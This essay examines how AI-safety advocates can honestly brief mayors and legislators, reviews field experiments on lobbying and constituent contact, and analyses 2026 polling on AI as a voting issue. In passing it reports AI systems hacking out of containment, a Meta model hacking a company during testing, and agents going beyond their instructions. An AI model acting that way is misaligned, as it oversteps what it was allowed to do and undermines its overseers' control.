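Some critics think warnings about extinction are wrong, however persuasive they are. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a Nature editorial that called such warnings "fearmongering" and a Washington Post article that called the risk "purely hypothetical". In *Artificial Intelligence*, a history of the term, the linguist Bender (2026) argues that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that scientists who speak of thinking machines are drawing on their audience's familiarity with science fiction. If Bender is right, a mayor can learn very little from a convincing fake voice about whether some other system might take over the world.

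In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026), a lawyer who is suing AI companies over copyright, calls doom scenarios "primarily a vessel for fear" and says they don't show a path to realistic policy. AI specialists are divided too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked some of them for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that current methods don't lead to general AI, and another was more worried about corporations using AI unethically. A third thought the biggest danger was that people would rule out catastrophe as impossible.

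The usual reply is that a disaster this large deserves attention even if it is unlikely. A 1% chance of losing all 50,000 people in a town is, on average, a loss of 500 lives, and no council would ignore a chemical plant that posed the same risk. Critics can answer that engineers calculate a plant's risk from past accidents, while the 1% here is somebody's opinion. They can also object that the same arithmetic would justify alarm about any imaginary danger once someone assigned it a probability.

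So the reply depends on evidence that the steps towards disaster are real. There is more such evidence now than in 2023, when Nature published its editorial. Butterick thinks AI systems could plausibly hack their way out of containment, and says this is already happening. But breaking into a company's computers is far from killing everyone, and nobody has shown that the remaining steps would follow. Kagan-Kans (2026) warns in *The left is missing out on AI* that people on the left who mock AI are leaving the debate about its long-term future to the right.

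A House of Lords committee took a middle position that would also be reasonable at a town hall. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the peers thought that fears for human existence were exaggerated and shouldn't distract policymakers from immediate problems, but that catastrophic risks couldn't be ruled out. An advocate can defend the claim that the risk is serious and disputed in front of any expert, but not the claim that AI will kill everyone.

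Overstating the risk of extinction can also be dangerous. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly written about existential risk from AI. The suspect had also reportedly posted on the online forum of PauseAI, which condemned the attack. Transformer suggests that political organising gives frightened people a better outlet, so advocates who mention extinction have another reason to offer people something lawful and useful to do about it.

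### Opening with jobs when the real worry is extinction

Advocates can honestly start with jobs, because people can care about several things and teachers begin with what a class already knows. Starting there becomes dishonest when listeners agree to something they would have refused if they had known its purpose.

Suppose a union officer signs a letter about AI and layoffs, and the group that wrote it then tells a senator that unions support a pause in AI development. The group has used the officer, even if every sentence in the letter was true. If the group had explained its larger aim and asked separately about a pause, it might have got only one signature, but the senator could have relied on that signature.

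Groups that open with extinction can have a similar problem if they count signatures for regulation as support for a ban.

Stories about everyday harms can mislead people too. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, "regardless of how common they may be". They say these stories work partly because people judge how often something happens by how easily they can recall an example. An advocate who relies on that effect without saying how common the cases are, or that nobody knows, is exploiting a known error in judgment. Claims about jobs need the same care, because mass unemployment is a forecast and may not happen.

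WeMove Europe, a campaigning group, combines both kinds of concern in its petition *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), which openly asks the EU to strengthen data protection and work towards a temporary pause on the most powerful AI. The petition also says that Meta's AI "hacked a real company". This is true, but the hack happened during a test, as CNN reported in "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing" (August 2026), and readers need that context to judge how serious the danger is.

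García Martínez offers a useful rule, "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." A group could ask whether it would be comfortable giving its talk on jobs and its talk on extinction in front of both audiences at once. A mayor can look up the group's website after the meeting, and will be less receptive next time if the home page features extinction prominently and nobody mentioned it.

### An opening for a mayor

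Here is how an advocate whose main concern is extinction could begin a meeting with the mayor of a mid-sized American city:

> Thank you for seeing me. I got involved in this because I'm worried that companies will build AI that nobody can control, and that it could kill a great many people, perhaps everyone. Some leading AI scientists share that worry and others think it's far-fetched. Nobody knows how likely it is. I've also come about a problem you can act on this month. Criminals can now use AI to copy a person's voice from a short recording, and one convincing call to your finance office could send a contractor's payment to the wrong account. I'd like to help with that even if I'm wrong about the rest. Could your finance staff call a number they already have on file before changing anyone's bank details? And would you consider writing to your state legislators in favour of independent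 safety checks on the most powerful AI systems? You can agree to either request without the other.

This takes a little over a minute. The mayor hears the advocate's real concern, and that people disagree about it, before hearing either request. The mayor can agree to the fraud check without believing anything about superintelligence, and the last sentence makes clear that agreeing to one request doesn't mean agreeing to both. If the line about wanting to help regardless isn't true, the advocate should leave it out.

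An advocate who expects the mayor to stop listening at the mention of extinction could start with fraud. This is just as honest, as long as the advocate raises extinction before the mayor agrees to anything. An advocate who mainly cares about fraud should leave extinction out, because bringing it up to sound important would also mislead the mayor about their main concern.

Some mayors will accept the fraud check but decline the letter. The advocate should then help with the fraud check and report only that, without listing the mayor among people worried about superintelligence.

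## Do briefings and letters change what politicians do?

Briefings and letters sometimes change what politicians do, mostly when the request is easy to grant and nobody opposes it. Field experiments test this by contacting officials chosen at random. In one, a 45-minute talk led some Brazilian mayors to adopt a simple tax policy. In another, phone calls from constituents won votes for a bill in Michigan. In four others, lobbyists had no detectable effect. The only published experiment on AI policy seems to be one from 2021, which measured whether state legislators clicked on links and signed up for a webinar.

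### Why counting signatures isn't enough

ControlAI collected 125 politicians' signatures in sixteen months, but nobody knows how many of them would have backed AI regulation anyway. Politicians who agree to a meeting may already be more open to the message than those who don't. Events also change minds, and a politician who took a briefing in spring 2026 and spoke up that autumn had spent the summer reading about AI agents that went beyond their instructions.

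Random assignment deals with both problems. Suppose a group wants to brief 200 councillors and picks half of them by lottery. On average the two halves will be alike in age, party and interest in AI, and they will read the same news. If 20 of the 100 chosen councillors then ask their council for a fraud check, and only 8 of the others do, the briefing is probably the reason, because luck alone would rarely produce a difference that large. The group has to count all 100 chosen councillors, including those who never turned up, because dropping the no-shows would mean comparing keen councillors with average ones again.

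### A talk for Brazilian mayors

The best evidence on local leaders comes from *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021). The researchers worked with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, which trains mayors at a large convention every four years. At the 2016 convention, they invited a random 881 of 1,818 mayors to an optional session on raising local tax revenue. A Brazilian instructor presented studies finding that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time, showed a sample letter and took questions. The mayors took home a printed summary.

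Interviewers phoned the town halls 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors the researchers had invited. They reached somebody in 81% of the municipalities. In the uninvited group, 32% of municipalities used reminders. Attending the session raised the chance of using them by about 10 percentage points.

Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the researchers couldn't simply compare attendees with everyone else. College-educated mayors, for example, were 15 points more likely to come. Instead they used the invitation:

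> effect of attending = (difference in adoption between invited and uninvited mayors) ÷ (difference in attendance between them)

An effect of 10 points for attendees therefore means a difference of about 4 points between the two whole groups. This assumes that an invitation has no effect on mayors who don't attend, which isn't quite true because the researchers later emailed absent mayors a link to the summary, though few clicked on it.

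For every 100 mayors invited, about 38 came and about four extra municipalities adopted the policy. If those 38 were otherwise like the uninvited mayors, about 16 of them would be sending reminders two years later, and 12 of the 16 would have done so without the talk. An organisation that counted all 16 as successes would overstate its effect fourfold.

The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 21 points. Finance staff gave almost the same answers as the mayors, which is reassuring because the staff had less reason to flatter the people who ran the session.

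Hjort and colleagues deliberately chose an easy policy. Reminder letters are cheap, bring in money that mayors already want, and aren't politically sensitive. A trusted organisation hosted the talk. The researchers also can't rule out that a bare recommendation would have worked as well as the evidence did. That would help AI safety groups, because they have no equivalent evidence for most of what they propose. For example, no comparable set of trials shows that outside audits reduce the chance of losing control of an AI system.

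In a separate experiment, the same researchers offered 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, the results of studies on early childhood programmes. On average, the officials would give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see a result. About three-quarters changed their estimates after seeing one. They gave larger studies more weight, though probably less than the difference in size justified.

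### A staffer and an advocate with the same facts

State legislators have much less power to act alone than a Brazilian mayor, but they can cosponsor bills. Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, used cosponsorship to measure the effect of briefings in a Southern state legislature. Each legislator received briefings on a random selection of veterans' bills. The briefings raised cosponsorship by about 5 percentage points, from nearly 10%.

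The effect also spread to officemates. Most of these legislators shared a suite with one or two colleagues. According to Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow*, for every ten legislators the research persuaded, about eight of their officemates were persuaded too. The timing fits this. Legislators got the reports between weeks five and eight of the session and began signing on around weeks eight and nine, and their officemates followed from about week ten.

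This experiment supports the idea that leaders follow one another, which local advocacy depends on. But these officemates had mostly chosen each other and tended to be friends from the same party with similar districts. Members of one town council might influence each other similarly, but two mayors who meet once a year at a conference probably wouldn't. Veterans' bills are also popular with both parties, so following a colleague carried little risk.

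The following year a citizen advocate joined the experiment (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023, *The Limits of Lobbying*). The advocate was a disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature and knew many of its members. The advocate and a staffer for the veterans' caucus gave the same information, in person, to different legislators chosen at random. The advocate met 22 of 24 legislators.

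Legislators cosponsored 16.3% of the bills on which they had no briefing, 13.5% of those the advocate explained, and 26.7% of those the staffer explained. Camp and colleagues conclude that nonpartisan staff may be more credible than outsiders. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the staffer happened to get more than a fair share of two bills that were popular anyway. After the researchers adjusted for differences between bills, the staffer's effect fell to 4 points with a standard error of 3.1, which isn't statistically significant. The advocate's effect was −1.2 points with a standard error of 2.1, so the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

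*Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (Zelizer, 2018) appears to report a second analysis of the same experiment, which has the same problem. The staffer's estimated effect falls from 16.7 points to 4.4 after adjustment. The adjusted effect on officemates is 6.4 points, larger than the effect on the people who had the briefing, which is odd and suggests a lot of noise.

The experiment also compared one staffer with one advocate. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, about working for the caucus and personally briefing about 75 legislators, so the staffer may well have been Zelizer. Someone who designed the study and knew the bills thoroughly could be unusually good at explaining them.

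### Three more experiments with lobbyists

Camp and colleagues ran their other three experiments in a Northern legislature with high salaries and year-round sessions. Each experiment covered about 200 legislators. Professional lobbyists for colleges emailed all of the legislators in the first two experiments and about half in the third, asking them to tweet in support of student aid or building grants.

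| Year | Tweeted support after the lobbyist's research | Tweeted support without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 2017 | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| 2018 | 0% | 0% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. In 2016 and 2017 the comparison group also received an email asking for a tweet, but without the page of research. Those two experiments tested whether adding research to a request helps, so they can't show whether the request itself had any effect. In 2018 the comparison group heard nothing from the lobbyist, but nobody in either group tweeted.

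These results don't show that lobbying is useless, because the lobbyists made contact only once or twice, late in the process, when the content of the bills was mostly settled. Much lobbying consists of building long relationships and helping with drafting, as when ControlAI helped write an amendment. Camp and colleagues also cite an experiment by Christian Grose and others in which lobbyists did change legislators' positions, but only when they took a staff member to dinner instead of meeting in the capitol. Most AI safety groups would rather not rely on that method, and ethics rules often limit it.

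The results count against the common belief that politicians will act once somebody explains the facts. The advocate in the South had good relationships, a popular cause and nearly perfect attendance, and still didn't measurably increase support.

### Calls and emails from constituents

In experiments, constituents have had more success influencing legislators than lobbyists have. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) describes an experiment that Bergan and Rick Cole built into a Michigan coalition's 2011 campaign for a law requiring every public school to adopt an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator immediately. Legislators were randomly assigned to receive 22, 33, 65 or no calls from these constituents. Those assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points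 more likely to vote for the bill.

Sixty-five calls had no more effect than 22. Bergan suspects that state legislators hear so little from the public about most bills that a handful of calls is enough. An earlier experiment in New Hampshire also suggests that a few messages can matter. According to a summary in *Writing your representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, about three emails per legislator raised support for a bill by 20 points. Each New Hampshire representative has only about 3,000 constituents, so three emails there might feel like a small movement.

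These effects are large, but they come from two bills in two states. Bergan warns that bullying was a fairly new issue with little media coverage and no clear party positions, and expects calls to matter less on well-known or polarising issues. AI is well known in 2026, so calls about it may have less effect.

Getting heard in Congress is harder. Noveck (2025) told a House subcommittee that Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year. That is about 2,900 a week for each of the 535 members, so 22 calls would be less than 1% of what one member receives in a week. A group with a few dozen volunteers should probably have them contact state legislators instead.

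The same Forum post estimates that 19,000 messages would have a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a vote in Congress, and that changing one outcome would cost about $58 million, including the value of volunteers' time. The figure for California is $3.1 million. These estimates depend on the effect per message, which the Michigan experiment doesn't establish. If 22 calls produced the 12-point effect, each accounted for about half a point, but if it took 65 calls, each accounted for less than a fifth of a point. The post acknowledges that its evidence is thin, and the dollar figures are little more than guesses.

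Message campaigns may also influence legislators less as they get cheaper. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* argues that an extra email now costs almost nothing to produce, so legislators learn very little from the number they receive. In its survey of state legislators, volume made no difference on prominent issues and counted against the sender on less prominent ones. The paper argues that a campaign's influence depends on whether the legislator trusts whoever is behind it.

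AI makes the problem worse. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether state legislators would answer letters written by an AI system. According to Beekeeper Group's *AI for Public Affairs* (2025), a public affairs agency's presentation, they sent about 32,000 emails to about 7,000 legislators, who replied to 15.4% of the AI-written ones and 17.3% of those written by people. The experiment measured replies rather than votes, and AI systems write much better now than they did then. But if legislators can't tell the difference, an email from a real constituent is weaker evidence that somebody cared enough to write it.

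A personal story might help. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* reports five randomised trials in which researchers emailed fact sheets on substance use to policymakers who already championed the subject. Emails got more clicks when they included the sender's own story, but not when they included somebody else's. This is a reason for an AI group to ask a pensioner who lost money to a voice-cloning scam whether they would like to write, instead of writing about them.

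Longer contact can affect how politicians use evidence. In an experiment with the US Congress published in 2021, Max Crowley and colleagues connected randomly chosen offices with researchers on child and family policy. Afterwards, those offices valued research more than the comparison offices did and used more of it in the bills they introduced. This is encouraging for groups that want to supply expertise, but politicians can use more research in their bills without changing which bills they support.

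### The experiment on AI policy

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran the experiment closest to this subject in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. They worked with a nonpartisan think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators and invite them to a webinar on AI. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and a comparison group got only background on the think tank.

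Schiff and Schiff (2023) report in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* that expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The difference was too small to matter. Both figures are relative increases, so if 10% of the comparison group had clicked on something, a 34% increase would bring that to 13.4%. Schiff and Schiff (2024) report in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that legislators responded equally well to ethical and economic emphases, whatever their party.

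Legislators engaged more in states that had not yet passed any AI legislation, which suggests that contacting legislators early helps. They also engaged more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. This is awkward for advocates, because the legislators with the least help most need information.

The experiment shows that an email about AI can get a legislator's attention. It didn't measure what legislators did about AI afterwards, and none of the emails mentioned extinction or a ban. Many state legislators have since voted on AI bills, so a story that was new to them in 2021 may be familiar now.

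### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Who made contact | What officials had to do | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hjort and colleagues | Trusted association and universities | Have staff send letters | +10 points |
| Zelizer | Caucus staffer | Cosponsor a popular bill | +5 points |
| Camp and colleagues, in person | Citizen advocate | Cosponsor a popular bill | None detected |
| Camp and colleagues, by email | College lobbyists | Tweet support for funding | None detected |
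| Bergan and Cole | Constituents | Vote for a little-known bill | +11 to 12 points |
| Schiff and Schiff | Nonpartisan think tank | Click or register | 28 to 34% more |

The effort and risk involved in a request probably matter a lot, but they can't explain everything, because asking politicians to tweet had no effect even though a tweet involves less of both than a vote. A mayor who sends reminder letters spends a little on postage and gets it back in taxes. None of these experiments asked a politician to do something that might end their career.

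Advocacy seems to work better when an issue is new. Politicians who haven't taken a position can agree without admitting a mistake, and their party may not have told them what to think. This advantage fades with time, and Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied 129 state legislators to examine how new issues such as AI become partisan.

These experiments provide the least evidence about organised opposition, because hardly any of their requests faced much of it. Business groups did oppose one of the veterans' bills, which encouraged paid time off on Veterans Day. Non-experimental evidence is also scarce, because few legislatures publish which groups support or oppose each bill (Butler and Miller, 2022). *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* uses records from three states that do, Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin. An AI advocacy group in those states could use the same records to look up its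 likely opponents before asking anyone to sponsor a bill.

The effect also depends on whether the official can act alone. A Brazilian mayor can tell the finance office to print letters. A legislator can cosponsor a bill alone but needs a majority to pass it, so persuading one legislator changes the law only if the vote is close or others follow.

The experiments differ in all these ways at once, as well as in country and decade, so six are too few to tell how much each factor contributes. They are still a better guide than intuition for comparing two requests.

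### A mayor and a legislator

Suppose a local group asks a mayor to train finance staff to recognise AI-assisted fraud. This is close to the Brazilian experiment. The training is cheap, nobody is likely to campaign against it, and the mayor may be able to order it that week. But in many American cities a professional city manager runs the staff, so the group would do better to brief the manager as well.

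Training is also a bit less attractive than reminder letters, because a town that trains its staff may never find out whether it prevented anything. If the Brazilian rates still held, inviting 100 mayors would lead to about four extra towns training their staff. That would be a decent result for one well-attended conference session but a poor one for a group that had to arrange 38 separate meetings, unless the training stopped a large theft.

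Suppose the same group asks a state legislator to support a ban on superintelligence. The legislator would have to take a public position that some donors, colleagues and employers dislike, on a subject constantly in the news, and couldn't deliver the ban even after agreeing. None of the experiments tested anything close to this. The nearest is probably the advocate's briefings in the South, which had no measurable effect on a far easier request.

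However, more than 70 British MPs and peers signed a letter backing a ban in September 2026. Some of them had known ControlAI for over a year, and no experiment has tested persuasion over that long a period. A briefing may be able to win support for a ban, but nobody knows how often one does, and the 10-point effect from Brazil is not a sound basis for a group's plans.

### ControlAI against eight other campaigns

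There is no experiment to draw on, but lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight similar campaigns. They concluded that it recruited politicians about as fast as any of them, with fewer resources. They disclose that they both have ties to ControlAI through Torchbearer Community and that ControlAI had a chance to comment on the draft, and they invite criticism.

Their figures for five of the nine campaigns allow a rough comparison:

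| Campaign | Who signed what | Signatures | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Parliamentarians, a statement on AI risk | 125 in 16 months | 8 |
| Zero Hour | MPs and peers, support for a climate and nature bill | 246 in about 5.5 years | 4 |
| People's Pledge | MPs, support for an EU referendum | 87 in about 12 months | 7 |
| The Big Ask | MPs, a parliamentary motion on climate law | 412 in 3.5 years | 10 |
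| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Local councillors, a pledge | 1,152 in about 2 months | 576 |

ControlAI compares well here, but less so when only MPs are counted. Its Westminster signatories were split about evenly between the two houses, so roughly 46 were MPs, or three a month. The People's Pledge signed up MPs more than twice as fast, and the Big Ask more than three times as fast. Those campaigns had advantages that ControlAI lacked. Boris Johnson joined the People's Pledge within ten days, and the Big Ask had a coalition of more than 100 organisations and about 200,000 people writing to their MPs.

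The remaining campaigns are even harder to compare because they count different things. Greenpeace collected pledges from 223,737 voters. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, counts members of parliamentary groups that it has supported over four decades. ControlAI counts signatures on a statement about extinction. lgonza and the co-author rate how demanding each request was and give ControlAI's a "high", which is debatable. Signatories have to agree that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, but the statement attributes the warning about extinction to experts and doesn't ask for a ban.

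The councillors' pledge is the most relevant case for local work. It took an online form, an existing network of activists and a war that was in the news every day, with elections approaching. The 1,152 signatories were about 6.8% of all councillors. The comparison gives ControlAI's share of parliamentarians as 8.9%, which seems too high because it implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the size of the Commons and Lords combined, while 32 of the 125 signatories sat in devolved legislatures. Counting those legislatures' members too lowers the share to about 7.4%.

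So councillors will sign a national pledge in large numbers when their own voters care about it. An AI group without a network of such voters shouldn't expect 1,152 signatures from an online form. The signatures also aren't evidence that any council did anything differently.

Campaigns can also lose the politicians they recruit. The Conservative Environment Network's caucus of MPs fell from more than 130 to 49 after the 2024 election. Recruitment speed is a poor measure of success. The Big Ask ended in the Climate Change Act, and the People's Pledge contributed to a referendum that took the UK out of the EU, while ControlAI has not yet changed a law. lgonza and the co-author still conclude that funding ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. Fast recruitment is a reason to look closely at ControlAI, but it isn't enough evidence for that conclusion.

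### Who gets to meet ministers

The same comparison uses official records to count AI companies' meetings with ministers from the last quarter of 2024 through the end of 2025. The companies and their allies had at least 530 documented meetings on AI. Of these, 314 were at the technology department, or about five a week, and industry outnumbered everyone else there by nearly nine to one. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings with that department, while everyone outside industry had 28 between them. ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister anywhere in government, and none at the technology department.

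These figures need some care because the records leave out meetings with ordinary MPs and peers, whom ControlAI mostly approached. Ministers also have good reasons to meet companies that want to build data centres or sell software to hospitals, and a meeting about either counts as "AI-related" even if it has nothing to do with safety rules. lgonza and the co-author acknowledge both points.

Still, the imbalance is large enough to matter. If a minister hears from industry every working day and from a safety group once a year, an MP's signature has to compete with a lot of industry lobbying. Local officials may be easier to reach because AI companies probably contact them much less often, unless their town has a data centre application.

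### A trial for a local group

A group that plans to brief local councillors can't brief them all at once, so it could use the same kind of waiting list as a workshop and choose the order at random.

Pennsylvania, with its 2,555 municipalities, would suit this trial well. The group would invite councillors, only one from each municipality, until 280 had agreed to a briefing. It would brief a random 140 in the next three months and the rest about nine months later. Taking one councillor per municipality would prevent those briefed early from passing the message to colleagues still waiting. The group should tell everyone from the start that it is studying its outreach.

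In each briefing, the group would ask councillors to do two things. The first is to ask at a public meeting how the municipality checks payment requests that might come from a cloned voice, which a councillor can do alone. The second is to propose a letter to Congress in favour of letting states keep their AI safety laws, which needs colleagues' votes and may divide the parties. Six months after the early briefings ended, and before the later ones began, volunteers who didn't know who had been briefed would read the minutes of all 280 councils. They would look for the payment question first, because the group would have registered it in advance as the main result.

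Suppose 5% of councillors would raise the subject anyway and the group hopes to increase that to 15%. The usual formula, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the standard level of significance, gives the number needed in each half:

> 7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 137

So 140 councillors in each half would be enough. The group would expect about 7 in the waiting half to ask the question and 21 in the other.

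Recruitment would take more effort than the briefings. The group would have to invite about 740 councillors if they accepted as often as the Brazilian mayors did, or 1,400 if one in five accepted a cold invitation. The first 140 briefings, at 45 minutes each, would take 105 hours, or about 14 briefings for each of ten volunteers.

If briefings raised the share from 5% to only 10%, a trial this size would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect. Groups in several states could run the same trial and combine their results. With about 435 councillors in each half, they would have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference. Comparing an advocacy group's briefers with a municipal league's would take nearly 700 councillors for each type of briefer to distinguish 10% from 15%, so that question is better left to a group with a larger budget.

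The trial's results would apply only to councillors who agree to meet, but those are the councillors a group needs to know about when deciding whether to hold more meetings. ControlAI could run the same kind of trial with legislators it hasn't approached yet, by having its advisers contact them in a random order.

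## How could worry about jobs, privacy and misuse become a voting issue?

Most Americans worry about AI, but few seem to choose a candidate because of it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), written for the polling centre AP-NORC, reports that in September 2026, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too quickly and about eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping it under human control a priority. When AP-NORC asked in October which issues were among the most important to people's vote in November's congressional elections, 85% included the economy and 35% included AI. State legislators may think it is dangerous to ignore AI if they see only the September figures, or decide that it can wait if they see only the October ones.

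### What polls measure

An issue becomes a voting issue when it changes whom people vote for or whether they vote. Before that happens, people usually have to worry about it, want something done, and care about it more than about most other issues. Pollsters measure each of these with a different kind of question.

Concern is the easiest part of this to measure. In April 2026, a Democratic and a Republican firm jointly asked 1,001 registered voters for Fox News whether AI mostly helps or hurts in several areas. On people's privacy, 63% thought it hurts and 13% thought it helps. On job creation in the US, the figures were 56% and 21% (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

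Policy polls show what people want the government to do. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that in September, 86% of adults told Quinnipiac University they supported independent safety standards for AI even if these slowed development. People can agree with this in a poll without giving anything up, and the same people may care much more about the price of their medicine.

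Salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. Pollsters can measure it by having people rate each issue separately. Gallup (2018) asks whether an issue will be extremely, very, moderately or "not that important" to someone's vote. This format produces high numbers because people can call ten issues extremely important. Asking people to name the country's most important problem in their own words produces much lower numbers, because each person gives only an answer or two and has to think of AI without being prompted.

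The effect on votes is the hardest thing to measure. People are not very good at explaining their own choices, so an experiment works better than asking them directly. Pollsters can show voters pairs of invented candidates whose party, age and position on AI vary at random, then calculate how much the position on AI changes which candidate voters choose.

Widespread worry about AI may change few votes. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 64,000 think AI is moving too fast but only 3,000 care about it more than any other issue. If half of those 3,000 already support the candidate who agrees with them, and one in five of the rest switches sides, 300 voters switch. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 600 votes, or 0.6 percentage points. That would decide only a very close race.

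### AI's rank from January to the eve of the vote

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in January 2026. But AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue, according to the firm's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*. AI had passed guns, climate change, abortion and gas prices, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*.

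Then the war with Iran began in February, and fuel prices surged. In September, 4% of Americans named fuel prices as the country's most important problem and 1% named computers or technology, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. The two firms measure importance differently, so these figures don't prove that AI fell behind gas prices again, but a new issue can easily become less important to voters when something more urgent happens.

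The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank partly funded by technology companies, attacked the Blue Rose slides as a Democratic messaging document. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) rightly criticizes some of the questions. One made people choose between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI and giving incentives to technology companies "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". With that wording, it isn't surprising that 58% chose helping workers and only 20% chose the incentives.

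Subtler differences in wording also mattered. Blue Rose found 18% optimistic and 39% pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, but 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic when it asked about AI's future development. Still, the worry also appears in other polling. Blue Rose found that 57% thought AI was moving too fast, which is lower than AP-NORC's 64%. Blue Rose also published AI's rank of 29th, which a firm that only wanted to make AI look important would be unlikely to do.

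In later polls, AI's importance to voters ranged from very low to fairly high. In July, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters which one issue they would most like their local candidates for Congress to talk about. Economic issues got 29%, and AI wasn't among the answers that reached 4%. *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the eve of the vote, in which 42% of registered voters said that limiting the construction of data centres was very important or the most important issue.

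| Poll in 2026 | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January, Blue Rose Research | Show how much 39 issues matter to them | AI 29th |
| July, Pew Research Center | Name one issue for candidates to discuss | AI below 4% |
| September, Gallup | Name the country's most important problem | Computers or technology 1% |
| 8–12 October, AP-NORC in EconoTimes | Say which issues are among the most important to their vote | AI 35% |
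| 1–19 October, Gallup in EconoTimes | Rate an issue's importance to their vote | Data centres "extremely important" for 30% |
| 29 October–2 November, Reuters/Ipsos in Lange | Rate the importance of limiting data centres | Very or most important for 42% |

The increase in these numbers during the year doesn't establish a trend, because the polls asked different questions. The last three mentioned AI or data centres to respondents, while the earlier Pew and Gallup questions did not. AP-NORC also let respondents choose several issues, and they named at least three on average, since the five results that EconoTimes gives add up to 337%.

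When Reuters/Ipsos asked people which issue mattered most in deciding how to vote, 48% chose the cost of living, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration. That leaves at most 13% for AI and everything else. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, likewise reports that the economy, healthcare and Iran led Gallup's final list. An advocate could fairly tell a local politician that many voters will say AI matters if asked, but very few will bring it up themselves.

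### Jobs

People worry more about other people's jobs than about their own. In a March 2026 Blue Rose poll, 79% of Americans were concerned about young people finding fewer job opportunities because of AI, while 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year.

Only 52% were concerned about themselves or a family member losing a job within a year for any reason, four points fewer than were concerned about losing a job to AI. This is strange because the first group should include everyone in the second. The difference could be noise, or the mention of AI may have prompted some of the worry.

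The labour market gave people some reason to be nervous. US employers added just 116,000 jobs in 2025 and cut 92,000 in February 2026, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Young graduates had the most trouble, as companies hired fewer people for entry-level work and gave AI as the reason. But employment totals don't show how much of this was due to AI rather than high interest rates, tariffs or ordinary caution, and companies have an incentive to cite AI because investing in it sounds better to shareholders than having hired too many people. To measure AI's effect, economists would have to compare similar jobs that AI can and can't do.

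Unemployment had not become a leading national worry by the autumn. Gallup found that 1% of Americans considered it the country's most important problem, while 13% named the cost of living. Worry about AI and jobs is therefore still mostly about the future. That could change quickly in one town if a large employer replaced its call centre with AI agents, even if the national figures hardly moved.

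Reassurance from local business leaders probably won't help much. In a Blue Rose poll, 67% of respondents did not trust leaders in government and technology who say that AI will not cause widespread job losses.

### Privacy and surveillance

Privacy got the worst result of the six areas in the Fox News poll, but only 30% of voters said AI hurts them personally, while 26% said it helps them and 43% said it makes no difference. So at least a third of voters thought AI hurts people's privacy without thinking it hurts them.

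One likely reason is that people rarely find out when they have lost privacy. A tenant may never learn that software used old data to reject an application, and someone who walks past a police camera may not know that it uses facial recognition. A worker whose employer monitors every keystroke does notice, but is more likely to take the problem to a union officer than to a candidate for Congress.

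Public anger about privacy doesn't always make it a voting issue. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 showed that the US government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Many people were angry, but surveillance did not become a leading issue in the next year's elections. Congress still ended the bulk collection in 2015, so privacy advocates can take some comfort that legislators sometimes act on issues few people vote on.

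Surveillance might matter more in local elections than in national ones. When a city council buys facial recognition, it votes in public, and residents can remember who supported the purchase. The issue could decide two seats on one council without showing up in national polls.

### Scams, deepfakes and other misuse

Victims of misuse are easier to identify than victims of privacy violations, since a person who sends money to a cloned voice knows what happened. In the late-2024 survey of UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 58% said they had come across AI-related financial fraud at least a few times, and the same share had come across deepfakes. People can't always tell whether a scammer used AI, so these figures measure what people believe they have seen.

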